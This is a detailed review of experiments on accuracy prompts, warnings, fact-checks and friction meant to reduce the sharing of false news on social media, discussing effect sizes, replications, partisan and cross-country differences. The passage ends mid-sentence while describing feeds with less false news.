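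Applying the estimated effects to the control group's rates gives these results:

| Group | Shared a false tweet | Shared a true tweet | False tweets among all those shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.0% | 29.7% | 49% |
| Extra click | 24.4% (−3.6 points) | about 30% (no change) | 45% |
| Warning | 16.5% (−11.5) | 37.8% (+8.1) | 30% |
| Fact-check offered | 14.4% (−13.6) | 21.9% (−7.8) | 40% |
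| Assess the tweets first | 13.9% (−14.1) | slightly under 30% (within chance) | about a third |

The extra click had much less effect than anything that mentioned truth. With nearly 800 people in each group, chance alone could shift the difference between the two groups by about four points in either direction, so even the fall of 3.6 points is uncertain. The warning, the fact-check and the request to assess the tweets each reduced false sharing by between two-fifths and a half, and the differences between these three could be due to chance. But offering a fact-check also reduced sharing of true tweets, and only the warning increased it.

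This looks like strong evidence that a message matters more than friction, but the 3.6-point figure measures only the effect of expecting another click. The main outcome was the first click, with which participants chose a tweet. By then, those in the extra-click group had read that a confirmation would follow but had not reached it, so the figure leaves out anyone who changed their mind at the confirmation screen. The effect of actually clicking may be larger. In the control group, 57.7% chose a tweet to share, but only 11.3% completed all the remaining steps to post it. Some who chose a tweet may never have meant to post anything, so the clicks may not explain the whole drop.

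The format may also have inflated the rise in true sharing. Participants could share only one of the four tweets, so someone who decided against a false tweet because of the warning could share a true one instead. Total sharing was only about three points lower in the warning group than in the control group, which is consistent with some people switching. In a real feed, people decide about each post as they see it, and rejecting one does not lead them to share another. The results also depend on just four tweets, whose appeal varied widely. In the control group, 23% chose the true tweet about student debt, while 7% chose the true tweet about school bathrooms.

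### How the model divides the effect

Guriev and colleagues went on to estimate why each treatment worked. Their model assumes that people share political news for three reasons: to persuade others, to show which side they are on, and to appear well informed. From these assumptions they derive the value V that a person gets from sharing a tweet:

V = α₀ + α₁ν + α₂π + α₃νπ

Here ν is how likely the person thinks the tweet is to be true, and π is how well its politics match their own, which is negative for a mismatch. The constant α₀ covers everything else that makes a tweet appealing, such as humor. The weight α₁ reflects concern for reputation, because well-informed followers will think less of someone who shares something false. The weight α₂ reflects the two partisan motives together.

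The sign of α₃ shows which partisan motive is stronger, persuading others or showing loyalty. True tweets are more persuasive, so a person who wants to persuade gains most from sharing believable news that favors their side. Doubtful news is better for showing loyalty, since only a committed partisan would risk sharing it. The estimate of α₃ was positive, which suggests that participants cared more about persuading.

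In the model, people decide whether to share anything and, if so, which tweet. A treatment can affect these decisions in three ways. It can change what people believe about the tweets, which the researchers estimated from participants' ratings of truth and partisanship. It can make people care more about their reputation, which leads them to choose more believable tweets. Or it can make sharing take more effort, so that people are less likely to share anything. The researchers then simulated each treatment with some of these effects switched off to see how much the others contributed.

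Changed beliefs accounted for almost none of the effect on sharing, even when people could read a fact-check. Concern for reputation and the added effort of sharing together contributed about ten times as much. Concern for reputation reduced sharing of false news and increased sharing of true news, while the added effort reduced both. The warning raised concern for reputation the most and took little effort beyond the extra click. Offering fact-checks and asking for assessments also raised that concern, but they took more time and mental effort.

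In the model, the extra click made sharing take slightly more effort and made people think a little more about their reputation. Both effects discouraged people from sharing false tweets, but they cancelled out for true tweets, so the click could reduce false sharing slightly without changing true sharing. Guriev and colleagues suggest that the announced click worked partly as a pause in which people considered how they would look. If so, even plain friction can make people think about accuracy, though only weakly.

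The split between "reputation" and "cost" depends on what the model includes under each label. "Reputation" means the extra weight that people gave to truth when they chose a tweet. The experiment did not vary who would see the tweet, so it cannot distinguish worry about followers' opinions from a dislike of spreading falsehoods. Under the inattention account, the same change would be a shift of attention towards accuracy. "Cost" is similarly broad. If a warning made someone wary of retweeting any political news, that would count as a cost in the model, even if the person took no longer to decide.

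The finding that beliefs played a small role also needs careful interpretation. Except in the group that assessed the tweets first, participants rated the tweets' truth after choosing what to share, when everyone was thinking about accuracy and had money at stake. If the warning made some people realise that the condom story was false before they shared it, and people in the control group realised this only when they rated it, the two groups' ratings would match. On average, participants gave the false tweets a 36% chance of being true and the true ones 77%, so many could tell them apart when asked.

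### The 2024 experiment

The same team ran a larger experiment with X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. The plan, preregistered as *Motivations to share true and false information online* (Guriev, 2024), was to split about 10,000 participants equally among a control group, a group offered a fact-check, and a group warned that false news circulates on social media. To avoid relying on four particular tweets, the researchers would draw each participant's tweets from a pool of 40, with ten for each combination of true or false and Democratic or Republican. Participants could still share at most one tweet.

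*Fighting misinformation with truth*, the team's June 2026 column for the Centre for Economic Policy Research, reported that prompting people to think before sharing can reduce misinformation more than fact-checking does. Users often had trouble telling true tweets from false ones. Both treatments worked substantially better when the choice included "uncontroversial" true news, which people could reliably recognise as true.

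The last result fits the suspicion that people switch from one tweet to another. A warning can make someone look for a safer story to share, but they need to see one and recognise it as safer. A feed full of disputed claims would contain fewer such stories. However, the experiment had no group that faced only an extra click, so it adds no evidence about what friction does without a message.

### Messages without a forced wait

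*I Think This News Is Accurate* tested two messages that took a moment to read but did not make participants wait afterward. In its first study, 550 Americans said whether they would share each of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw an alert that the headline might be fake, and another saw a message that had them endorse the headline as accurate. Across the studies, endorsing accuracy reduced the sharing of false news and increased the sharing of real news. Participants decided about each headline separately, so switching from a false headline to a true one cannot explain the increase.

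What people think about during an interruption also seems to matter. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Pennycook and colleagues in which participants who first judged whether a headline was accurate showed better sharing discernment afterwards. Participants who first judged how funny a headline was showed no similar improvement, although they too had stopped to consider a headline. This is good evidence that the subject of the question matters, but participants answered it only once, at the start, so the experiment is weaker evidence about pausing before every share.

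Longer tasks reduced false sharing more than accuracy prompts did, but the longer pause may not be the reason. Explaining each headline cut false sharing by about 30% and judging each claim's accuracy cut it by 37%, compared with a pooled 10% for the prompts in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*. Those prompts came before a whole series of headlines, while the longer tasks made people consider the truth of every item just before deciding whether to share it. Asking about accuracy that often could produce the larger effect even if people answered instantly.

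## How much accuracy prompts change in survey experiments

Most of the prompts behind the pooled 10% figure take only seconds. In the most common version, participants rate the accuracy of a single headline unrelated to the news they are about to see. Researchers usually present this as a pretest for another study so that participants do not guess its purpose. The control group goes straight to the sharing questions.

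*Developing an accuracy-prompt toolkit to reduce COVID-19 misinformation online* (Epstein and colleagues, 2021) compared this prompt with several others in spring 2020. Some participants said how important it was to them to share only accurate news. Others read four short digital literacy tips developed by Facebook. Others learned that over 80% of earlier respondents thought it important to consider accuracy before sharing, a message psychologists call a descriptive norm. In a longer version of the rating task, participants judged several headlines and found out after each one whether they were right. Researchers have also tried a 30-second video styled as a public service announcement, and a question about how important it is to share only news that one has thought about in a reasoned way.

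The tips and the longer rating task give participants a little help judging news, but the other prompts depend entirely on what participants already know.

### The first experiments

In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) began by comparing what people believe with what they would share. They showed 36 political headlines to about 1,000 Americans, who either judged whether each was accurate or said whether they would consider sharing it. Participants rated true headlines as accurate 56 percentage points more often than false ones, but were only 6 points more likely to consider sharing them. One false headline reported the arrest of over 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. Only 16% of Republicans rated it as accurate, but 51% would consider sharing it. When asked how important it was to share only accurate content,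 participants most often answered "extremely important".

They then tested the single-headline prompt in two experiments on Mechanical Turk, with 727 and 780 people who sometimes shared political content. Participants rated how likely they were to share each of 24 headlines on a six-point scale, which the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The prompt lowered willingness to share false headlines by 5.5 points in the first experiment and 5.8 in the second, while willingness to share true ones hardly changed. Sharing discernment was 2.0 times as high as in the control group in the first experiment and 2.4 times as high in the second.

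These points are fractions of the answer scale, so they do not show how many people changed their minds. A fall of 5.5 points is just over a quarter of one step on the six-point scale. It may mean that many people became slightly less willing to share, or that a few became much less willing.

A third experiment used 1,268 participants from Lucid, a survey supplier that matched the sample to the American population on age, gender, ethnicity and region. Rating a headline's accuracy raised sharing discernment by 5.4 points, and answering the question about importance raised it by 3.8. Rating a headline's humor had no detectable effect.

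In a further experiment with 710 people, Pennycook and colleagues asked one group to judge the accuracy of each headline immediately before deciding whether to share it. They used the results to divide the control group's sharing of false headlines into three parts. They attributed about 51% to inattention, because that portion disappeared when people had to judge accuracy first. Another 33% came from confusion, since people believed those headlines and still wanted to share them. The remaining 16% came from people who were willing to share headlines they had just judged false.

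This is some of the strongest evidence for the inattention account, but the 51% may be too high. Someone who has just called a headline false may be embarrassed to say they would share it, even if they knew all along that it was false. The analysis would count that person as inattentive. The figure also applies only when people are asked about accuracy before every sharing decision.

In March 2020, *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* extended the single-headline prompt to news about the pandemic. The 856 participants, recruited through Lucid, considered 15 true and 15 false headlines. In the control group, willingness to share true headlines exceeded willingness to share false ones by 0.050 standard deviations (Cohen's d). With the prompt, the gap was 0.142, or 2.8 times as large.

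Both gaps are very small, and the control group's could easily have been zero, since its 95% interval runs from −0.033 to 0.133. Dividing by such a small, uncertain number gives an unstable ratio. If the control group's gap had been 0.10, well within that interval, the same gap with the prompt would have been only 1.4 times as large. The 3.9-point gain is a steadier measure.

### The 2021 replication

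The following year, an independent team repeated the COVID-19 experiment for a programme that checks published findings, and found a ratio of 1.4 (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021, *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions*). They planned a first sample with a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters the size of the original. If they found no effect, they would recruit more people and analyse everyone together.

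In the first sample of 701 Americans, sharing discernment was about 0.5 points higher with the prompt (interval −1.6 to 2.6). This result is compatible with no effect or a modest one, but not with the original estimate of 3.9 points. The researchers then recruited another 882 people, and across all 1,583 participants the prompt raised sharing discernment by 1.5 points (interval 0.3 to 2.7). The gap in sharing between true and false headlines was 0.14 standard deviations with the prompt and 0.10 without it.

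The gap with the prompt was therefore the same as in the original experiment. The effect was smaller because the control group discerned better. Roozenbeek and colleagues suggest that people may have become more alert to COVID-19 falsehoods as the pandemic went on. They had also replaced some outdated headlines and recruited through a different company, and either change could have affected the result.

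On its own, the replication gives weak support for a small effect. The pooled result has a p-value of .017, but the researchers allowed themselves a second test, with more people, if the first failed. Using the usual 5% threshold for both tests raises the risk of a false positive to roughly 8%. A simple remedy is to halve the threshold to 2.5% for each test. The main analysis would still pass, but another version of the same regression, with a p-value of .026, would narrowly miss. In a Bayesian test by Roozenbeek and colleagues, the data were only 1.7 times as likely if the prompt improved discernment as if it did nothing.

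### Twenty experiments pooled

The largest body of data comes from *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022), which pooled 20 experiments that their own group ran between 2017 and 2020 with 26,863 American participants. Overall, prompts raised sharing discernment by 3.8 percentage points, from a baseline of 5.3. On the original six-point scale, that is about a fifth of one step.

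| Prompt | Gain in sharing discernment | Change in sharing false headlines | Relative reduction in sharing false headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | +3.8 points | −3.4 points | 10% |
| Rating one headline | +3.4 | −2.7 | 8% |
| Prompts without any headline rating | +3.9 | −3.9 | 11% |
| Headline rating repeated or combined with other prompts | +5.4 | −4.8 | 16.5% |

Repeating or combining prompts seems to help, but these figures come from different sets of experiments with different headlines and participants, so the comparison is not controlled. The second and third rows are more informative because very different prompts had much the same effect, which suggests that the effect comes from bringing accuracy to mind, not from the particular task.

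It also partly answers the worry that participants were trying to please the researchers. The aim of a question about the importance of accuracy is easy to guess, while that of a headline rating disguised as a pretest is less obvious. If participants were mainly trying to please the researchers, the more obvious prompts should have worked much better. The norm message tells people fairly directly how they ought to behave, yet Epstein and colleagues found no clear effect when they used it alone.

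An earlier study found that the headlines survey participants are more willing to share also get more shares on Twitter. This supports using sharing intentions to compare headlines, but doesn't show that a 10% fall in intentions would mean a 10% fall in actual sharing.

### How one result can sound large or small

In the same data, sharing discernment rose by 3.8 points, a relative increase of 72%, and willingness to share false headlines fell by 10% in relative terms. The relative increase in discernment is so large because discernment was very low to begin with.

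Epstein and colleagues collected 9,070 completed surveys in which each participant saw 20 headlines about COVID-19, half of them true, and answered yes or no to whether they would consider sharing each one. In the first round, without a prompt, participants said they would consider sharing 54.1% of true headlines and 48.3% of false ones, a gap of about 6 points. Rating one headline, reading the tips and answering the question about importance each widened the gap by about 3 points, or roughly 50%. The longer rating task with feedback widened it by about 6 points, or 100%.

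Suppose a 3-point gain came entirely from sharing fewer false headlines. Someone who would have shared 48 of 100 false headlines would now share 45, about 6% fewer, and would still share 54 of 100 true ones. The gap between the two would grow from 6 points to 9, which could be reported as a 50% improvement even though the person would share only 3 fewer false headlines.

Another group in the same study rated 67.7% of the true headlines and 40.9% of the false ones as accurate, a gap of 27 points. A prompt that raises the gap for sharing from 6 points to 9 therefore closes about a seventh of the difference between sharing and judging. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from these overall percentages, is 0.69 for judging accuracy and 0.15 for sharing. The prompt in the example would raise the sharing figure to 0.22, so truth would still have little influence on what people say they would share.

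### A meta-analysis by the method's developers

Pennycook and Rand helped to develop accuracy prompts, and every experiment in their meta-analysis came from their own group. One advantage is that they had access to all the group's data, and 11 of the 20 experiments were unpublished at the time. A meta-analysis of only published work can overstate an effect because experiments that find nothing often go unpublished. Pennycook and Rand also analysed every experiment the same way, so they could not choose the method that gave the best result for each one.

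The researchers did not preregister the meta-analysis, and they preregistered only five of the experiments. They set the rules for including studies before pooling them, but they had run the experiments themselves and could already have known many of the results. Still, the exclusions do not look self-serving. Of 32 possible studies, they left out five with participants outside the United States, two from a test platform that still had bugs, and one without fact-checkers' ratings. They also left out four that asked about accuracy before every sharing decision, and including those would probably have made the effect larger.

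A research group tends to make the same choices in each experiment, which is a harder problem to fix. If its usual headlines or wording happen to suit the prompt, all 20 experiments will overstate the effect, and pooling them will only make the inflated estimate look more precise. Pennycook and Rand added the replication by Roozenbeek and colleagues as a check, and the average changed little. But the replication had 1,583 participants, compared with nearly 27,000 in the other experiments, so it could hardly have changed the average much.

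The gain in sharing discernment also varied across the 20 results, and nearly four-fifths of that variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. The gain was larger on Mechanical Turk than in the more representative samples from Lucid and YouGov, where it averaged 3.0 points. It was also larger for sets of headlines where the control group had low sharing discernment.

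Gains from accuracy prompts tend to be larger when the control group discerns less well. This could explain the weak replication, since its control group discerned comparatively well. But part of the pattern may be an artefact, because the gain is the prompted group's discernment minus the control group's. If the control group scores low by chance, the starting level looks poor and the gain looks large, even if the prompt works equally well everywhere.

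### The "shoves" experiment

Another independent team found no clear benefit. Porter, Wood and colleagues (2024), in *Shoves, nudges and combating misinformation*, compared an accuracy prompt with a blunter message, which they called a shove. The shove described misinformation as a serious problem, told readers they had the power to make a difference and urged them to call out fake news. In August 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 4,900 people from Mechanical Turk to the prompt, the shove, an unrelated news article or no message. Participants then considered 16 posts: three false, one true and 12 ordinary viral posts that no one had fact-checked, including a *Peanuts* cartoon.

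The accuracy prompt asked participants to rate two implausible posts, one real and one fake, from an earlier experiment by Pennycook and colleagues. The prompt lowered willingness to share false posts by 0.06 on the six-point scale, a change that chance could easily explain. The shove lowered it by 0.20.

This result is weaker evidence against accuracy prompts than it first appears. The 3.4-point average fall in the meta-analysis equals 0.17 on a six-point scale. The interval for the prompt's effect in this experiment runs from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.06, so it just includes that average. Reading the article unrelated to misinformation lowered willingness to share false posts by 0.12, twice as much as the prompt did. That article should have had no such effect, so differences of about a tenth of a point in this experiment probably mean little.

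The participants were also unusually willing to share. The control group's average willingness to share false posts was 4.03 out of 6, compared with the equivalent of about 2.7 in the meta-analysis. Some participants may have clicked "likely" without much thought, although everyone in the analysis had passed an attention check.

The prompt looks worse when judged by sharing discernment. It lowered willingness to share the one true post by 0.05, almost exactly as much as for the false posts, so discernment barely changed. One true post is a weak basis for measuring discernment, but the result shows no sign of the usual gain. The shove did little better. It lowered willingness to share the true post by 0.16 and the ordinary posts by 0.11, so it worked largely by making people warier of sharing anything.

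Porter and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that accuracy prompts can sometimes work, but they also cite a failed replication by Gavin and colleagues (2022). *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* used an explicit prompt that told people spreading misinformation is wrong and asked them to consider the accuracy of the next headline. The researchers chose this stronger wording because effects in earlier prompt research were "typically small to very small".

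### Less false news or more true news

The experiments differ on whether prompts work by reducing the sharing of false news or increasing the sharing of true news. The results in the table are converted to points on the 0–100 scale.

| Source | Change for false news | Change for true news | Change in sharing discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Mechanical Turk experiment by Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues | −5.5 | −0.2 | +5.3 |
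| Second Mechanical Turk experiment in the same paper | −5.8 | +0.7 | +6.5 |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues, both samples | −3.0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Pennycook and Rand, 20 experiments | −3.4 | +0.6 | +3.8 |
| Porter and colleagues, accuracy prompt | −1.2 | −1.0 | +0.2 |

In the meta-analysis, nearly all the gain came from people becoming less willing to share false news, so general caution cannot explain it. In the two experiments by independent teams, willingness to share true news fell slightly. Neither drop was distinguishable from chance, but it is still possible that a prompt sometimes makes people a little more reluctant to share anything.

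In the first COVID-19 experiment, by contrast, the gain came from greater willingness to share true headlines, as Roozenbeek and colleagues point out. The original researchers had predicted in their preregistration that the prompt would reduce sharing of false headlines. The experiment did not confirm this prediction, and the published article did not mention it. The researchers did analyse discernment as planned, so they did not switch to a more favourable measure.

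These patterns may arise because people can respond only to whether a headline seems true, which can differ from whether it is true. For 15 of the experiments, Pennycook and Rand had other participants' ratings of how accurate each headline seemed. The less accurate a headline seemed, the more the prompt reduced willingness to share it, with an average correlation of 0.77. Roozenbeek and colleagues found the same relationship in their replication, with a correlation of 0.57.

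Whether prompts mainly reduce sharing of false news or increase sharing of true news may depend on which headlines the researchers choose. Many of the true headlines in these experiments were far from obviously true, and in some of the studies people rated only about 60% of them as accurate. A prompt gives people little reason to share a true story they doubt. Pennycook and Rand expect prompts to increase sharing of more plainly true news. The 2024 experiment by Guriev's team fits this, since its warning worked better when the choice included true news people could easily recognise.

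An accuracy prompt might encourage people to share a false story they find convincing, so it should reduce sharing most for stories they already find implausible.

The difference also matters in practice, because sharing more true news doesn't stop a particular falsehood from spreading. Roozenbeek and colleagues note that a single viral story can cause serious harm.

### Whether prompts change belief

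A person who decides not to share a false story may still believe it. Most prompt experiments cannot show whether belief changed, because researchers avoid asking the same participants about both sharing and accuracy. They do this because the accuracy question would itself act as a prompt.

The inattention account gives little reason to expect accuracy prompts to change belief, because people who are asked to judge whether a headline is accurate are already thinking about accuracy.

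*Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone* (Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 7,286 participants. The studies tested whether an accuracy prompt and an inoculation video, which taught people to recognise emotional manipulation, helped them tell true headlines from false ones. The researchers based the headlines on real true and false news, and varied whether the wording was emotionally manipulative. The video made people better at spotting manipulation. Neither the video nor the prompt by itself made people better at telling true headlines from false ones, but the two together did.

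People who received both came to believe more true news. This is useful because Pfänder and Altay found in their meta-analysis that people doubted true stories more often than they believed false ones. The usual claim for accuracy prompts, however, is that they stop people from believing false news.

One possible explanation for the combined effect is that emotional language is an unreliable guide to truth. False news often uses it, but true stories can too. Someone who has just learned to spot manipulation may reject a true story because of its tone. A reminder about accuracy could help them judge whether a story is true separately from how it is written.

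*Can this new way to fight misinformation work*, a summary from Smith School of Business, describes a similar combination in another experiment. Some participants unscrambled words related to truth and deception before seeing evidence about various claims. Neither this task nor high-quality evidence was enough on its own, but together they improved people's judgements. In both experiments, prompting people to think about truth helped only when they also received something to reason with.

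In an earlier experiment with 2,971 people, Porter and colleagues found that the shove did reduce belief in false posts, lowering their accuracy ratings by 0.14 points on a four-point scale. However, they did not analyse belief in the true posts that participants also saw. The message warned that people were spreading lies, so it may have made participants more suspicious of all the posts without making them better at telling true from false.

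An accuracy prompt could still reduce false beliefs among people who never saw it. Familiarity can make a false story seem truer, so anyone who decides not to share it may protect their followers from believing it. The size of this benefit would depend on how far the story would otherwise have spread.

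## For whom, for how long and in what kind of feed accuracy prompts work

The average gain of 3.8 points in sharing discernment comes from Americans who considered one headline after another within minutes of seeing a prompt. Social media users differ in politics, country and attentiveness, and they see news mixed in with holiday photos and jokes, perhaps long after any reminder about accuracy. Researchers have varied most of these conditions and found much larger gains in some than in others.

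### American conservatives

In 2022, a group led by Sander van der Linden, a Cambridge psychologist who had worked on the replication of the COVID-19 experiment, wrote to the journal *Psychological Science* that accuracy prompts had "little to no effect" on Republicans. According to Fleischman (2024), in *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides*, Pennycook took the letter seriously because most American research on the sharing of false news concerns Republicans, so a prompt that failed with them might not be worth using on a large scale. Many studies have also found that American conservatives are more likely than liberals to believe misinformation. It is unclear whether conservatives are more susceptible or are targeted with more misinformation, according to van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) in *Using Psychological Science to Understand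 and Fight Health Misinformation*.

In the experiments pooled in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread*, prompts worked less well for Republicans than for Democrats on Mechanical Turk, although they still raised Republicans' sharing discernment by 3.7 points. In the more representative samples, party made no detectable difference. Mechanical Turk samples are not designed to match the population, and the Republicans in them may be unusual. Without a prompt, they shared about as discerningly as the Democrats on Mechanical Turk, whereas Republicans in the representative samples were clearly less discerning than Democrats.

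The two camps then agreed to test the question together in an adversarial collaboration, in which people with clashing theories jointly design a study to test their competing predictions. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had taken part in such projects. The scholars reported more work at the start than in an ordinary collaboration, but generally only minor personal conflict.

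The joint study, *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (Martel and colleagues, 2024), pooled 21 experiments with 27,828 participants and analysed them in 70 different ways. An analyst has to decide whether to leave out certain participants, which kinds of prompt to include, and who counts as a Republican or conservative, which could mean preferring the party, calling oneself conservative or having voted for Donald Trump. All these choices are defensible, and each can change the answer. If a researcher reports only one combination, a critic can suspect that another would have given a different result. Running many combinations shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice. The two teams also preregistered the project, which made it harder for either side to drop results it disliked.

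Prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses, which contradicts the claim that they have little to no effect on this group. It is harder to tell whether prompts help Republicans less than Democrats. The prompt that asks people to rate a single headline, which van der Linden's side had named as its critical test, did work better for Democrats. The difference between the parties was statistically significant in half of the 70 analyses.

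Those 70 analyses reuse the same participants, so a chance difference between Republicans and Democrats could appear in many of them at once. Analysing the data in more ways also cannot correct a problem that all the experiments share, such as measuring only sharing intentions. Still, half is far more than the one in twenty that chance would produce on average, so a small party difference is more likely than none. Pennycook told Fleischman that the teams never fully agreed on this point, but that any difference was too small to detect easily.

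Accuracy prompts reduced the sharing of false headlines by 3.3% to 14.6% among Republicans and by 7.6% to 19.1% among Democrats, depending on the prompt and the analysis. In the experiments that Pennycook and Rand pooled, willingness to share false headlines without a prompt averaged 34 on a 0–100 scale. If both groups started at that average, it would fall by about 1 to 5 points for Republicans and about 3 to 7 for Democrats.

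An accuracy prompt mostly discourages people from sharing headlines they already doubt, so people who believe more false headlines have fewer to reject. A smaller effect among Republicans would therefore not necessarily mean that they care less about truth.

### Attentive and inattentive people

The effect of accuracy prompts depended more on participants' attentiveness than on their party. Eight of the experiments pooled by Pennycook and Rand included questions to check whether participants were reading. Prompts raised sharing discernment by 3.9 points among the two-thirds who passed at least half of these checks, but by only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance, among the third who failed most of them. Participants answered the checks after the prompt, so the prompt might have affected who passed, but the difference is large, and it is unsurprising because a prompt cannot do much for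 someone who has not taken it in.

Prompts also helped people more if they did well on the trick questions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, but even those who got every question wrong gained about 3 points. Age made a difference only in the representative samples, where prompts helped older people more.

### Sixteen countries

Arechar, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, ran the same experiment at the same time in countries including Argentina, China, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. Because COVID-19 was news everywhere, they could use the same set of 45 headlines about it in every country. The 34,286 participants were social media users, matched to each country's population on age and sex, and each saw ten true and ten false headlines. One group rated how accurate the headlines were. The other three groups said how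 likely they would be to share them. One of these groups received no treatment, one first rated the accuracy of a single unrelated headline, and one first read four digital literacy tips.

On average, rating a headline raised sharing discernment about twice as much as the tips did. But participants in every country rated the tips as more helpful, so asking users which intervention they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

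The prompt's effect varied widely between countries, and chance explains only about a quarter of that variation. The effect was larger in countries where people told true headlines from false much better when judging accuracy than when deciding what to share. These countries tended to be richer, more democratic and less collectivist. Arechar and colleagues expect prompts to do little where this gap is small, because people there may already share with care or may be unable to tell which headlines are false. Participants in India, for instance, believed false headlines more than twice as much as those in the United Kingdom, while belief in true headlines varied little across countries.

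Across the 16 countries, the prompt tended to have a larger effect where there was a larger gap between how well people judged news and how well they chose what to share (a correlation of 0.76). As in the pooled American experiments, some of this correlation may be an artefact, because a control group that scores low by chance inflates both the gap and the effect. Such chance low scores are likely, since each country had only about 540 people per group.

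Comparing headlines avoids the problem, because the people who rated their accuracy never answered the sharing question. The less accurate they thought a headline was, the more the prompt reduced other participants' willingness to share it, with a correlation of 0.91. This is better evidence that prompts work only on falsehoods people can recognise.

Several researchers have since reanalysed the data. Le Foll, Leung and colleagues (2025), in *A Comment on Arechar et al.'s (2023) "Understanding and Combatting Misinformation"*, found many of the statistical results robust, but had trouble telling how closely the analysis followed the preregistered plan. Plank (2025), in *Prompting better sharing quality of COVID-related headlines*, excluded about half the participants because they failed an attention check, took extremely long or gave every headline the same rating. Among the rest, the prompt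 lowered willingness to share false headlines by 0.19 on the six-point scale (3.8 points on the 0–100 scale) and true ones by 0.07 (1.4 points), so discernment rose by 2.4 points. Unlike the pooled American experiments, this analysis suggests that a prompt also makes people somewhat more reluctant to share true news.

Pit (2025), in *Accuracy prompts increase discrimination ability in news sharing*, used signal detection theory to separate two effects of an accuracy prompt. The prompt made people better at distinguishing true from false headlines when deciding what to share (sensitivity, or d′, rose from 0.73 to 0.84), and it made them share less overall. Pit's estimates imply that, for a typical participant and headline, the prompt lowers the chance of being willing to share from about 35% to 29% for a false headline and from about 63% to 61% for a true one.

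Pit also tested whether prompts weaken the pull of congenial news, in this case headlines that matched a participant's attitude to COVID-19 vaccines. People were more willing to share such headlines and much worse at telling the true ones from the false, and the prompt changed neither tendency. By contrast, Pennycook and Rand had found that prompts raised sharing discernment 1.5 points more for headlines that suited a participant's own party. They suggest this is because people share more of those headlines to begin with, so sharing has further to fall. On either result, accuracy prompts leave most of the appeal of congenial news in place.

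### Kenya and Nigeria

Most of these participants belonged to survey panels. For *Battling the Coronavirus 'Infodemic' Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria*, Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey (2023) instead recruited people through Facebook advertisements and questioned them through a Messenger chatbot. Participants saw four posts before the treatment and four after it, half of them true, and said whether they wanted to share each one publicly on their Timeline or privately through Messenger. Many of the false posts promoted supposed cures for COVID-19.

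The researchers first tried 40 combinations of treatments on 4,761 people. As answers came in, an algorithm assigned more people to the treatments that had worked best for similar users. The researchers then tested the most promising treatments on 10,531 new people. A fresh sample matters because the best of 40 combinations usually does well partly by luck, so its original result would overstate its effect.

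In the second stage, an accuracy prompt reduced the sharing of false posts by 2.3 percentage points, or 4.9% in relative terms. The interval runs from 0.35 to 4.2 points, so the effect could be trivial or close to the American average. Fact-check labels and links to related articles, which platforms already used, had no detectable effect.

Users in the control group were willing to share about 47% of false posts and 68% of true ones. This 21-point gap is about four times the 5.3-point gap in the pooled American experiments. Prompts tend to help less when people already discern well, which may explain the modest effect, though the posts were different too. Participants were about three points more willing to share false posts privately than publicly. An experiment that asks only about public posting could miss some sharing through messaging apps, the dominant form of social media in many countries.

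### How long the effect lasts

In Kenya and Nigeria, the researchers measured a prompt's effect on only the four posts that followed it. Roozenbeek and colleagues had suggested that a prompt might work only on the first few posts after it, based on an exploratory analysis of their replication. If so, a platform would have to show prompts constantly.

Pennycook and Rand tested whether the effect of accuracy prompts fades as people see more headlines. They ran eight experiments with 10,236 participants, who each saw 20 to 30 headlines. The prompts raised sharing discernment by 6.5 points over the first four headlines and by 4.5 points over the rest, with no sign of further decline after the first four.

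The overall downward trend narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .062), and the researchers concluded that the effect did not significantly decay. This is weak evidence that it did not decay at all. The figures are also consistent with the effect shrinking by about a third early on and then staying stable for the rest of the session. A session lasts only minutes, so the data cannot establish whether a prompt seen in the morning still has an effect that evening.

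Repeating prompts might keep their effect from fading, or people might learn to ignore them. The survey experiments that combined or repeated prompts found larger gains, but they showed all the prompts before the first headline, so they didn't test whether later reminders help. In a week-long trial on Facebook and X, the effect of three different prompts a day showed no significant fading.

### News mixed with other posts

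In the usual survey, participants see only news and must answer a question about every headline. Bhardwaj, Martel and Rand (2023), in *Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders*, instead gave 1,524 American social media users a scrollable feed of 12 true news posts, 12 false ones and 48 social posts, half of them political. Participants could share a post, like it, do both or do neither. Before seeing the feed, some rated the accuracy of one headline.

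The prompt raised sharing discernment by 1.7 percentage points, which was less than half the pooled average and barely statistically significant. Sharing of false news fell by 8.8% in relative terms, close to the pooled 10%. A lower baseline would explain why the absolute effect was small while the relative one was typical, since people may share less when they can scroll past posts. If nearly all the gain in discernment came from false news, the control group must have shared roughly a fifth of the false posts.

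The prompt did not detectably change the sharing of social posts. This matters because a platform would hesitate to adopt a prompt that made people post less about their own lives.

The prompt also did not change how much more people liked true news than false. Participants shared false news more than any other kind of post but liked it least. People may like a post to show approval or friendship, with little regard for whether it is true. Likes can still help a story spread, because most platforms use engagement data to decide what to show people. A prompt that reduces shares but not likes may therefore limit a story's reach less than one would expect from the drop in shares.

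A third group saw the prompt and purple borders around all the news posts. The borders drew attention away from social posts and increased sharing and liking of both true and false news, so making people notice news is evidently different from making them think about whether it is true.

### Less false news in the feed

False news still made up half of the news in that feed, far more than most people see. The experiment with the explicit prompt, which told people that spreading misinformation is wrong, varied this proportion. Its 1,387 American participants scrolled through one of three simulated feeds:

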